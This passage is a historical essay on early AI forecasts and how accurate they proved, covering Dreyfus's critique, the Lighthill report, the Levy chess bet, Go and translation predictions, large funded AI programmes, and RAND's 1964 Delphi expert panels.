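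### Not by these methods: Dreyfus at RAND

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most detailed early critique of AI. The RAND Corporation hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND in 1964 and expanded it into *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965).

He started with Simon's four predictions of 1957, whose deadline was still two years away, and compared them with results in four areas. In each area he found early progress followed by unexpected difficulty.

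Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but Dreyfus found little progress in chess. In 1956, a program had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement he could find was that programs could play on a full board, though badly. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

In problem solving, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers gave it. By 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

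American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook "grim". In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe Morse code and read some hand-printed letters. But in 1957 a researcher had promised that in about two years a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance, and no such device existed in 1965.

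### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Dreyfus thought that researchers had solved the easy problems and wrongly assumed that the rest were similar. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the Moon, even though no amount of climbing would get him there.

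This mistake later became known as the first-step fallacy. In 1982 a *Fortune* journalist, whom Muehlhauser quotes, described it as assuming that a simple working system is "the first step to a practical, intelligent machine".

It is a fallacy to assume that early progress must lead to the final goal, but comparing it to climbing a tree to reach the moon doesn't help anyone tell which work is a dead end. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain tasks, and funding for them soon fell to almost nothing. Those networks also seemed to be a dead end, but today's language models descend from them.

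### What Dreyfus said programs lacked

Dreyfus argued more specifically that progress would stop because people rely on three abilities that programs lacked.

Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for an awareness of things outside the centre of attention. In a transcript that Newell and Simon had published, a chess player says he notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking the pieces one by one. He believed that the look of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook before he began to calculate.

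People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned a logical proof by leaving out the minor steps. But they themselves had sorted its twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones, so Dreyfus argued that they had supplied the insight before the program ran.

Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" could mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, or staying a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and listeners make it only as precise as they need to. Dreyfus borrowed the example "The box was in the pen" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation. Readers know that this pen must be a playpen because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and that giving a computer an encyclopedia of such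 facts was a fantasy. Language models now routinely interpret sentences like this.

Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry, but he considered this hopeless in practice because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. His title, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", makes a similar point. Alchemists failed to make gold from lead, and physicists eventually succeeded only by working on the atomic nucleus.

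He sorted intelligent activities into four groups and predicted how well digital computers would do in each, so his claims are unusually easy to check.

| Activity | Dreyfus's examples | What he expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | programmable | correct |
| Simple formal tasks | checkers, simple logic, reading a typed page | programmable | correct |
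| Complex formal tasks | chess, Go, harder mathematical proofs | limited success | wrong |
| Everyday, informal tasks | riddles, natural language, recognising distorted patterns | no program possible | wrong by the 2020s, though hand-written rules did fail |

His main success was predicting that hand-written rules would not work well for ordinary language and vision. Researchers tried to write such rules for about half a century, with poor results. The systems that now handle these tasks learn from examples instead.

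Modern neural networks run on digital computers, whereas Dreyfus had written that machines capable of everyday understanding "could not be digital computers" and that further progress required an entirely different kind of hardware. Shannon's guess was closer. Modern networks do spread each function over many components, as he had suggested, but those components are simulated on ordinary digital machines.

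The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on rapid search and rules for evaluating positions, the kind of method that Dreyfus had thought was near its limit.

### Dreyfus against Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. According to chess.com's *MacHack Attack*, the program escaped from a difficult position with a series of checks and eventually checkmated him in the middle of the board.

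People still argue about whether Dreyfus's 1967 loss to the chess program Mac Hack refuted him. The anthropology blog of CASTAC repeats the story that he believed a computer could not beat even a child. In 1965 he wrote that a child had beaten a program and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", which was a claim about the programs of the day. It may have been wrong even then, since the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* credits a program by MIT students with beating amateurs by 1962. Dreyfus called himself a "rank amateur", as *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack VI" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes, so his defeat showed only that a program could now beat a weak player. In four tournaments in 1967, Mac Hack won three games, drew three and lost twelve.

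Dreyfus's defenders can't clear him completely, because he also made arguments about the future that were wrong. He wrote that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot", since a program that ignores some moves to save time will sometimes ignore the winning one. He immediately conceded that this was only a practical objection, as a machine could in theory calculate everything. But a few pages later he argued that programs relying on rules of thumb would eventually reach a limit in principle, not just in practice.

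### Two verdicts

Muehlhauser got the impression from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI that Dreyfus argued badly, knew little about the state of the field and deserved the silence he got from most researchers. Seymour Papert did reply, in a long 1968 memo called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* and subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". In it he made two criticisms that look fair today. He accused Dreyfus of assuming that if he couldn't imagine how an algorithm would do something, no algorithm could, and he found nothing but "muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess.

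Muehlhauser had expected to agree with McCorduck, but changed his mind when he read Dreyfus's 1965 paper. He found its criticism of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the AI researchers who replied often misrepresented it. He counts *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), which includes Dreyfus among its five case studies, as agreeing with him. On this view, Dreyfus was right on many points, though he overstated some of them and his tone did not help.

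Muehlhauser reaches his verdict partly by reading "digital computer" as "digital computer programmed in the style of the time". This reading fits most of Dreyfus's argument, and in a later essay Dreyfus and his brother distinguished researchers who manipulated symbols from those who simulated neurons. But it is generous, because Dreyfus said that the hardware itself had to change. Dreyfus deserves credit for predicting that the methods of the time would not succeed, with chess as a serious exception, but not for his claim about digital computers.

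### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, was also an outsider. Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an independent view of AI, and he spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The Council published his survey with four responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He objected to the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem solving. He blamed its failures mainly on the combinatorial explosion. He found that programs worked only when people put a lot of detailed knowledge of one narrow subject into them.

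In 1972, scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He correctly sided with those who thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

His predictions about narrow tasks were less accurate. He wrote that reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but postal services were sorting handwritten mail by machine in the late 1990s. He thought programs could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. By 1997, shops were selling dictation software with a vocabulary of thousands of words.

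Lighthill also predicted that over the next 25 years AI would break up into separate specialities and that general research would lose prestige and funding. Both happened to some extent, but his own report helped cause the loss of funding in Britain, so this is weak evidence of foresight.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, replied in the same volume that the research Lighthill condemned was basic science with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy agreed in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He also disputed Lighthill's use of automatic aircraft landing as proof that conventional engineering worked better than AI. McCarthy pointed out that those systems had radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would be a different problem.

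McCarthy conceded that people who believed they had found a general method had published predictions that failed, and he asked them to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He also mentioned a £250 bet, which he later lost, that chess programs would improve enough by 1978.

### Could a careful reader have told them apart?

Muehlhauser tried to imagine himself in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have believed optimists like Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come to agree with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He admits he can't know this, because he can't forget what happened next.

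A forecaster's credentials would have been a poor guide to accuracy. Simon and Minsky were leading experts, while Pierce disclaimed any expertise and Dreyfus was a philosopher who often insulted people. A reader could have learned more by checking the arguments. Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem applies equally to brains, as readers could have noticed in 1961. Dreyfus's evidence was also easy to check. For example, he reported that a leading cyberneticist had praised a computer's geometry proof as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof was usually credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

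Dreyfus's mistake would have been much harder to see. He described the stalled projects accurately, and in 1965 nobody could point to a digital computer that had learned to understand language or recognise faces. A cautious reader might still have noticed that a few years of slow progress can't establish a permanent limit, particularly as Dreyfus admitted that faster machines might extend what computers could do.

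Even the critics who turned out to be right did not say when to expect human-level AI. Shannon looked ahead only a decade or two, Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, and Pierce and Dreyfus gave no dates.

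## Narrow goals with a clear result: chess, Go, translation and national programmes

Nobody disputes that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas people still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. Forecasts about games usually name a date and have a known outcome, so a scorer can tell whether they were too early or too late. Translation is harder to score, because people disagree about how good a translation has to be. Large research programmes can also be treated as forecasts, because they had a target, a deadline and a budget.

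One simple measure of accuracy is the actual wait divided by the wait the forecaster expected. In 1957 Simon gave computers ten years to win the chess championship, and they took forty, so his ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 means the forecast date was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. The ratio is fairer than a count of years, because missing by thirty years is much worse in a ten-year forecast than in a hundred-year one.

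Simon's forecast made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* reprints a chess expert's recollection of reading about the program behind the forecast and laughing "because I knew too much about chess". No computer has ever been world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, but the match was not for the title. Most people still count the win as fulfilling the forecast, since Simon was clearly talking about playing strength.

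### The Levy bet

In August 1968, at a party during a workshop in Edinburgh, John McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he thought this was nonsense, having easily beaten an early program a few weeks before. He offered to bet £500, at a time when he earned £895 a year, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) values the £500 at $1,250.

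Other researchers joined the bet. Seymour Papert wanted to bet that a program would win within five years, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and bet him £250 on the original deadline instead. A chess programmer added another £250, and in about 1974 Michie doubled his own share, bringing the total to £1,250.

Levy saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977, because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978 against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University that ran on a powerful computer in Minneapolis. Levy made quiet moves that would only pay off further ahead than the program could search. He nearly lost the first game this way but drew it, and then won two. In the fourth he tried a risky opening to see what would happen,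 and lost. He won the fifth, and with it the match by 3½ to 1½, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid him promptly.

Chess ratings show how close the match was. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. Levy scored 70%, which corresponds to a gap of about 150 points. He thought that the real gap was at least 200, because he had taken an unnecessary risk in the fourth game.

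In 1979 Levy bet another $1,000 that he would stay unbeaten for five more years, and won again. By then he could see that the programs were catching up. In 1989 Deep Thought, built by the team that later built Deep Blue, beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted. His defeat came 21 years after McCarthy's ten-year forecast, a ratio of 2.1, and 20 years after Papert's five-year forecast, a ratio of 4.

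Levy's long-range forecasts were much worse than his bets. In 1973 he speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master, his own rank, before 2000, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He could defend the first claim only on the technicality that chess officials give titles to people. By 1979 he had changed his mind. In an *Omni* magazine interview, reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he was certain that a computer would become a "terrifyingly good world champion" through sheer computing power. He also expected computers to become 100,000 to a million times faster within a decade, but doubling every 18 to 24 months would make them only about 30 to 100 times faster. In 1996 he reversed himself again and said he would stake his life on Kasparov's being able to beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov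 lost the first game but won the match 4–2, and Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.

### Why the date of the chess victory was predictable

In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, explains that to choose a move, programs like Deep Blue list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on. A ply is a single move by one player. With about 38 choices at each turn, looking 12 plies ahead means examining 38¹², or roughly 10¹⁹, positions.

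Alpha-beta pruning makes this manageable. Suppose the program has already found that move A gives it an advantage. If it then finds a reply to move B that gives the opponent at least a draw, it can reject B without examining the other replies. This reduces the number of positions to about its square root, which is around four billion for 12 plies. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, so it could search that many in around twenty seconds.

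At the end of each line of play, the program adds up the values of the pieces and some points for their placement. Hsu thought that Deep Blue probably evaluated a single position no better than a middling amateur. It won by evaluating an enormous number of positions.

Each extra ply made such a program 200 to 300 rating points stronger, enough to win about four games out of five against the previous version. Slate and Atkin believed their program played like a typical keen tournament player, rated 1400 to 1600. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000.

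With pruning, searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by the square root of 38, or about six. If computers double in speed every 18 to 24 months, they become six times faster in about four or five years. As a rough estimate, faster hardware alone should therefore add one ply, worth 200 to 300 points, in that time, or roughly 40 to 75 points a year.

In a 1990 book, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil found that the best chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year, and he expected one to beat the world champion before 2000. He later said he had thought 1998 the most likely year. Deep Thought played at about 2550 on the American scale in 1988, and Hsu puts world-champion level at about 2900. From these figures, a program gaining 45 points a year would close the 350-point gap in nearly eight years, which gives 1996, a year before Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

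Kurzweil's method worked partly because he used it late. Levy's estimate of Chess 4.7 implies a rating of at most about 2300 on the American scale in 1978, so programs gained an average of around 30 points a year from then until 1997. Applying 45 points a year from 1978 would have predicted a win in 1991, six years too early. Before the late 1970s there was no useful trend. Most programmers had tried to make computers consider only the moves that a person would find sensible, which according to Hsu kept programs from getting past the level of an ordinary tournament player.

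### Chess without general intelligence

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program this strong would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue proved Hofstadter wrong within 18 years. He had already conceded the point in 1996, after it won its first game against Kasparov, saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Levy had made the better forecast in the same year as Hofstadter's book, because he looked at how the programs won their games.

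Many of the founders had assumed that a machine would need understanding to play great chess. People need it because they can examine only a few dozen positions before each move, but a machine that examines billions can do without it. McCarthy told Levy in 1978 that he didn't mind losing their bet, because he had expected to win it with an intelligent program and all the real progress had come from brute force. He later compared computer chess to genetics research devoted to breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

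Deep Blue's methods were also hard to use for anything else. Its 480 special chips were built to search chess positions, and grandmasters had helped to choose the features that it scored. Chess has fixed rules, a small number of legal moves and a definite winner, and both players can see the whole board. Few jobs share these features. So even someone who had known in 1957 that a computer would beat the champion in forty years would have been at least 28 years too early if they had expected human-level AI at the same time.

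### Go: a century that lasted 19 years

According to Smithsonian Magazine, critics said after Deep Blue's victory that chess had been relatively simple and that Go was the true test. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game, "maybe even longer". He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of play.

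Hut had good reasons. By the newspaper's count, a player has about 200 possible moves at each turn in Go and 35 in chess, so four moves can be played in 1.6 billion ways in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Even with pruning, a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to search 14 moves ahead. The search would not have helped much, because there was no simple way to tell who was winning. A single stone can lead to the capture of a large group that looked safe. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best Go programs, called brute force "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

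A foundation in Taiwan offered $1.4 million for a Go program that could beat a human champion. The offer was due to expire in 2000, and Go programmers joked that they hoped it would be extended by a century or two.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. The win over Lee came 19 years after Hut said it might take a hundred.

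Go programs improved because of two inventions that he could not have known about. The first was Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006. In its simplest form, the program plays out a position many times with random moves and counts how often each side wins, so it needs no formula for judging the board. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) suggested that this use of randomness might finally let computers master the game. The second was deep learning. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, both trained using human games and games AlphaGo played against itself.

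Hsu had predicted in 2007 that a Go machine of world-champion strength would be possible within ten years. The date was right but his reasoning was largely wrong, so scoring the forecast on its date alone would overstate its accuracy. He expected to build the machine by brute force, with about a million times Deep Blue's speed. That figure combined three gains of a hundredfold each, from better chips, from running 480 of them together and from ten more years of progress in hardware. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

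Expertise in computer Go didn't guarantee accuracy either. Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search to Go, guessed in 2014 that it might take another ten years for a program to beat the top players, though he said he disliked making predictions. Programs reached that level in two years.

| Forecast | Years expected | Years taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer is chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4 |
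| McCarthy, 1968: program beats Levy | 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
| Kurzweil, 1990: computer beats chess champion | about 8 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Hut, 1997: computer beats people at Go | 100 or more | 19 | 0.19 or less |
| Hsu, 2007: Go machine of champion strength | up to 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Coulom, 2014: computer beats top Go players | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Writers remember several of these forecasts because they were badly wrong, so their average means very little. But they show that pessimists can miss by as large a factor as optimists. Hut was off by a factor of more than five and Simon by a factor of four. Both assumed that a computer would have to play somewhat as a person does, which Simon thought was nearly within reach and Hut thought was very far off.

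The article that quoted Hut also predicted that if a computer beat a Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. AlphaGo could only play Go, but its methods were more general than Deep Blue's. Within two years of the match against Lee, DeepMind had a single program that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone.

### Translation in "five, perhaps three" years

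On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The operator knew no Russian. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown team, said that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". People often shorten this to a promise that translation would be solved within three to five years, which omits the "may well be" and the restriction to certain fields.

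The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the team had chosen sentences that suited them. A larger vocabulary creates far more ambiguity. If each word in a twenty-word sentence has just two possible translations, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Most are absurd, but a program needs some way to reject them.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was the first person to work on machine translation full time, at MIT from 1951. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, because a translator has to know facts about the world, such as the sizes of boxes and pens. He still thought computers could be useful if people either accepted poor quality or had an editor correct the results.

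Claude Shannon held a milder version of this view. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he called the results so far "only mediocre" and thought a program would need at least some primitive notion of meaning to produce first-rate translations. He expected this to take some time, but he didn't say it was impossible.

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences under John Pierce, reported on a decade of government-funded research on machine translation. The committee defined machine translation as producing a useful text with no human translation or editing. It found that, by this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It also found that human translators were cheaper and not in short supply. The American government then cut off nearly all funding for the research.

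ALPAC's forecast was right if "immediate" means the next several years. But the report also made American researchers much less likely to prove the forecast wrong, and the Lighthill report later had a similar effect on general AI research in Britain.

How wrong Dostert was depends on the standard. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins from English into French with little correction, thanks to their small vocabulary and repetitive phrasing. If weather bulletins count as an important functional area, what he expected in five years took 23, or 4.6 times as long. Most readers would probably require translation of ordinary prose in several languages. Google's translation service became much more fluent when it switched to neural networks in 2016. If that met the standard, his forecast took 62 years to come true, about 12 times as long as he expected.

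By 2026 people routinely read news, e-mails and technical documents in machine translation without an editor, at least between widely used languages. That satisfies ALPAC's definition. Contracts, medical instructions and literature still usually need a human check, and quality is lower for languages with little written text to learn from. The report on the 2024 results of the field's main annual competition is subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

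Bar-Hillel was right that translators need knowledge of the world, but language models learn much of it from their training text.

### Four plans with budgets

A research plan that states a goal, a date and a cost is a forecast that the money will be enough to reach the goal by that date. The table lists four well-known examples, with approximate costs that are not adjusted for inflation.

| Plan | Target | Deadline | Money | Result |
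|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, US Navy, 1958 | a machine that could read and write | about one year | $100,000 | by 1960, a machine that learned to recognise simple shapes and letters |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982 | computers that could reason, converse and translate | ten years | $400 million | fast parallel computers for logic programs, with few users |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1983 | a self-driving army vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle planner | about ten years | $1 billion | useful parts, but not the planned machine intelligence |
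| Cyc, US, 1984 | enough common sense for a program to learn by reading | about ten years | perhaps $200 million over four decades | millions of hand-written facts and rules, without the expected ability to learn |

The perceptron was an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters a simulation of it on an IBM 704, which learned after about fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The next day's newspapers reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious, and that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. These larger claims had no deadline, and newspapers may have exaggerated them. Several have since come true with much larger neural networks, but computers were not fast enough for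 these until about half a century after Rosenblatt's work.

Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981. Engineers would build parallel computers designed for logical inference, and programs on them would understand speech, interpret pictures and translate. The engineers built the computers, but nobody knew how to write the programs, and ordinary computers were getting faster and cheaper every year, which removed most of the reason to buy special ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. Some of the project's leaders said that they had only ever meant to develop parallel computing for logic, and that other people had added the grander goals. By that standard the project largely succeeded, but it fell short of the original publicity. Language models achieved most of the publicised abilities about forty years after the project started,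 which would be another ratio of 4.

In the United States, DARPA designed Strategic Computing around three military applications, so that each would force researchers to solve problems in vision, speech and reasoning on a schedule. The land vehicle learned to follow roads, and in 1987 it also drove about 600 metres across rough country at three kilometres an hour, slower than walking pace. DARPA stopped work on it soon afterwards. The programme paid for important research on parallel computers and speech recognition, and in 1991 the military used an AI planning tool to organise transport for the Gulf War. In 2005 several robot cars finished a 212-kilometre desert course in a DARPA race. If this is what the planners had in mind in 1983, it took 22 years instead of the ten they had planned.

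Douglas Lenat started Cyc because he believed programs failed outside narrow subjects for lack of common sense. He planned to have his staff type in facts that nobody bothers to write down, for example that people who are asleep can't hear you. He expected that after about ten years the program would know enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. In 1986 he thought this might take about 250,000 rules. The staff eventually entered over 20 million facts and rules, and Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became able to learn the rest by itself. Lenat's estimate of the knowledge required was too low by a factor of at least eighty, a far larger error than for any date in the chess table.

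### Why funding rewards promises

Suppose two equally good laboratories apply for the same grant. One says that it will have a talking computer in ten years, and the other says that it will take forty and may not work. An official who must show results within a few years has a reason to choose the first. If that laboratory misses its target, the official may have left the job by then, and the damage to the field's reputation hurts every laboratory, including the one that gave the honest answer. This kind of competition creates a selection bias, in which the record shows optimistic plans even when most researchers are cautious, because the cautious plans get no money.

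In a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said that AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce. He worried that the new enthusiasm would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment, as had happened before.

Governments also exaggerated in response to each other. After Japan announced its project, American companies formed a research consortium, MCC, where Cyc began. Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report, and DARPA used the Japanese threat to argue for Strategic Computing. None of them had much evidence that the Japanese plan would work, but they acted because it might.

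Levy's bet with McCarthy had the opposite incentives. Each man stood to lose money if he was wrong, and neither gained anything by sounding more confident than he was. They also agreed on the test in advance.

### What the 1980s boom was about

Muehlhauser gives several pieces of evidence that the boom was about expert systems, not human-level AI. Daniel Crevier, who was there, remembered that broad AI had seemed many years away while programs for narrow expert tasks suddenly seemed close. In a 1984 *Fortune* article, Minsky and Roger Schank, another prominent researcher, said the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought real advances in machine intelligence would need new breakthroughs. Muehlhauser also checked a collection of published predictions and found only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971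 and 1992. All three were based on estimates of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

This is convincing for the companies that bought and sold expert systems, but less so for the government plans, which included conversation, translation and driving across open country. These are not narrow expert tasks. Lenat also wanted Cyc to have the general knowledge that expert systems lacked. Muehlhauser himself calls the evidence mixed. The boom probably had two parts, a large commercial one with modest technical aims and a smaller public one that still pursued some of the ambitions of the 1960s.

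By 1984, some AI researchers feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. Drew McDermott opened a panel that year by describing a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. He used the phrase "AI winter" at the panel and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public.

McDermott also described a worst case. Within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, start-ups would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for anything called AI. He said he didn't think this was very likely. By 1989 DARPA had cut its AI spending and given up on the vehicle, the market for specialised AI computers had collapsed, and many of the start-ups were failing. The Japanese project ran for its full ten years, but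 few people outside Japan still saw it as a threat.

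## Polls of experts, 1964–2007

Nearly all the forecasts described so far came from people who chose to publish them. A poll also collects answers from people who would not have published a forecast, so it can test whether Simon, Minsky and Good were typical of their field. Polls have a selection problem too, because the organiser decides whom to ask and many of those people don't reply. They were also rare, and Muehlhauser knew of only one before 2005 that asked computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive.

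### RAND's panels of 1964

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own, usually more than once. They answer anonymously, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague or give way to a good speaker. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method, starting in the late 1940s. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used it to forecast up to fifty years ahead.

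They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average only 14 or 15 members replied in each round.

The science panel first listed inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the answers to 49 items. In the second round, members gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave the item a 50% chance of arriving, and took the median of those years. In the third round, they told the members how far they agreed and asked those with unusual dates for their reasons.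 In the fourth, they passed on the minority's reasons and asked again about the items still in dispute.

One item was the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality. The panel's median date fell from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, a shift of 67 years in about four months. The middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2050 at first and from 1980 to 2000 by the end.

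Gordon and Helmer suspected that the range had narrowed because they had made the wording clearer, and they were even less sure why the median had moved. The panel's membership had also changed between rounds. Another possible cause is that only members with unusually early or late dates had to explain themselves, so moving to the middle saved work. A Delphi panel can therefore come to agree without getting closer to the truth. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the forecasts were reliable, and they accepted that the method could not predict unexpected breakthroughs.

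### Household robots before clever machines

The automation panel estimated when 25 developments would occur, and Gordon and Helmer listed them in order of median date. This order is also a forecast, and it is easy to compare with what happened.

| Place in the order | Development | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | direct links from shops to banks to check credit and record sales | common from the 1980s |
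| 5 | office automation displaces 25% of the work force | no displacement on that scale for decades |
| 9 | automated searches for legal information | on sale from 1973 |
| 10 | automatic translation with correct grammar | about 2016 between major languages |
| 11 | automated rapid transit | driverless lines from the early 1980s |
| 16 | widespread use of robots as household servants, refuse collectors and sewer inspectors | robots inspect sewers, but household servants are still rare in 2026 |
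| 18 | a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | probably by the mid-2020s |
| 21 | automated highways and car autopilots | driverless taxis in some cities by the mid-2020s |
| 23 | a direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | not yet; implants help a few paralysed patients |

The panel's forecasts were good for searching records and moving payments, which need little understanding, but poor for language and physical work. It expected robot servants to be in widespread use before anyone had built a machine with an IQ above 150, and it expected both before the end of the century. The high-IQ machine has probably come first. The panel took housework to be easier than an intelligence test, which is the mistake that Moravec's paradox describes.

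Gordon and Helmer defined the IQ machine unusually well for the time. It had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and they counted that as understanding. No program could do this in 2000, but language models now can, and the leading ones solve much harder problems, so the forecast has probably come true about a quarter of a century late. But an IQ score means less for a machine that may have been trained on thousands of similar questions.

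The science panel's list also puts automated language translators before reliable weather forecasts, which had a median date of 1975, so the panel expected translators within 11 years. In 1966, ALPAC reported no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. If Google's switch to neural networks in 2016 met the panel's standard, the wait was 52 years, at least 4.7 times as long as the panel expected, a ratio no better than Simon's for chess.

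Although computers could barely translate a sentence at the time, almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but the majority thought measures such as retraining would prevent the worst.

### Separate dates for prototypes and products

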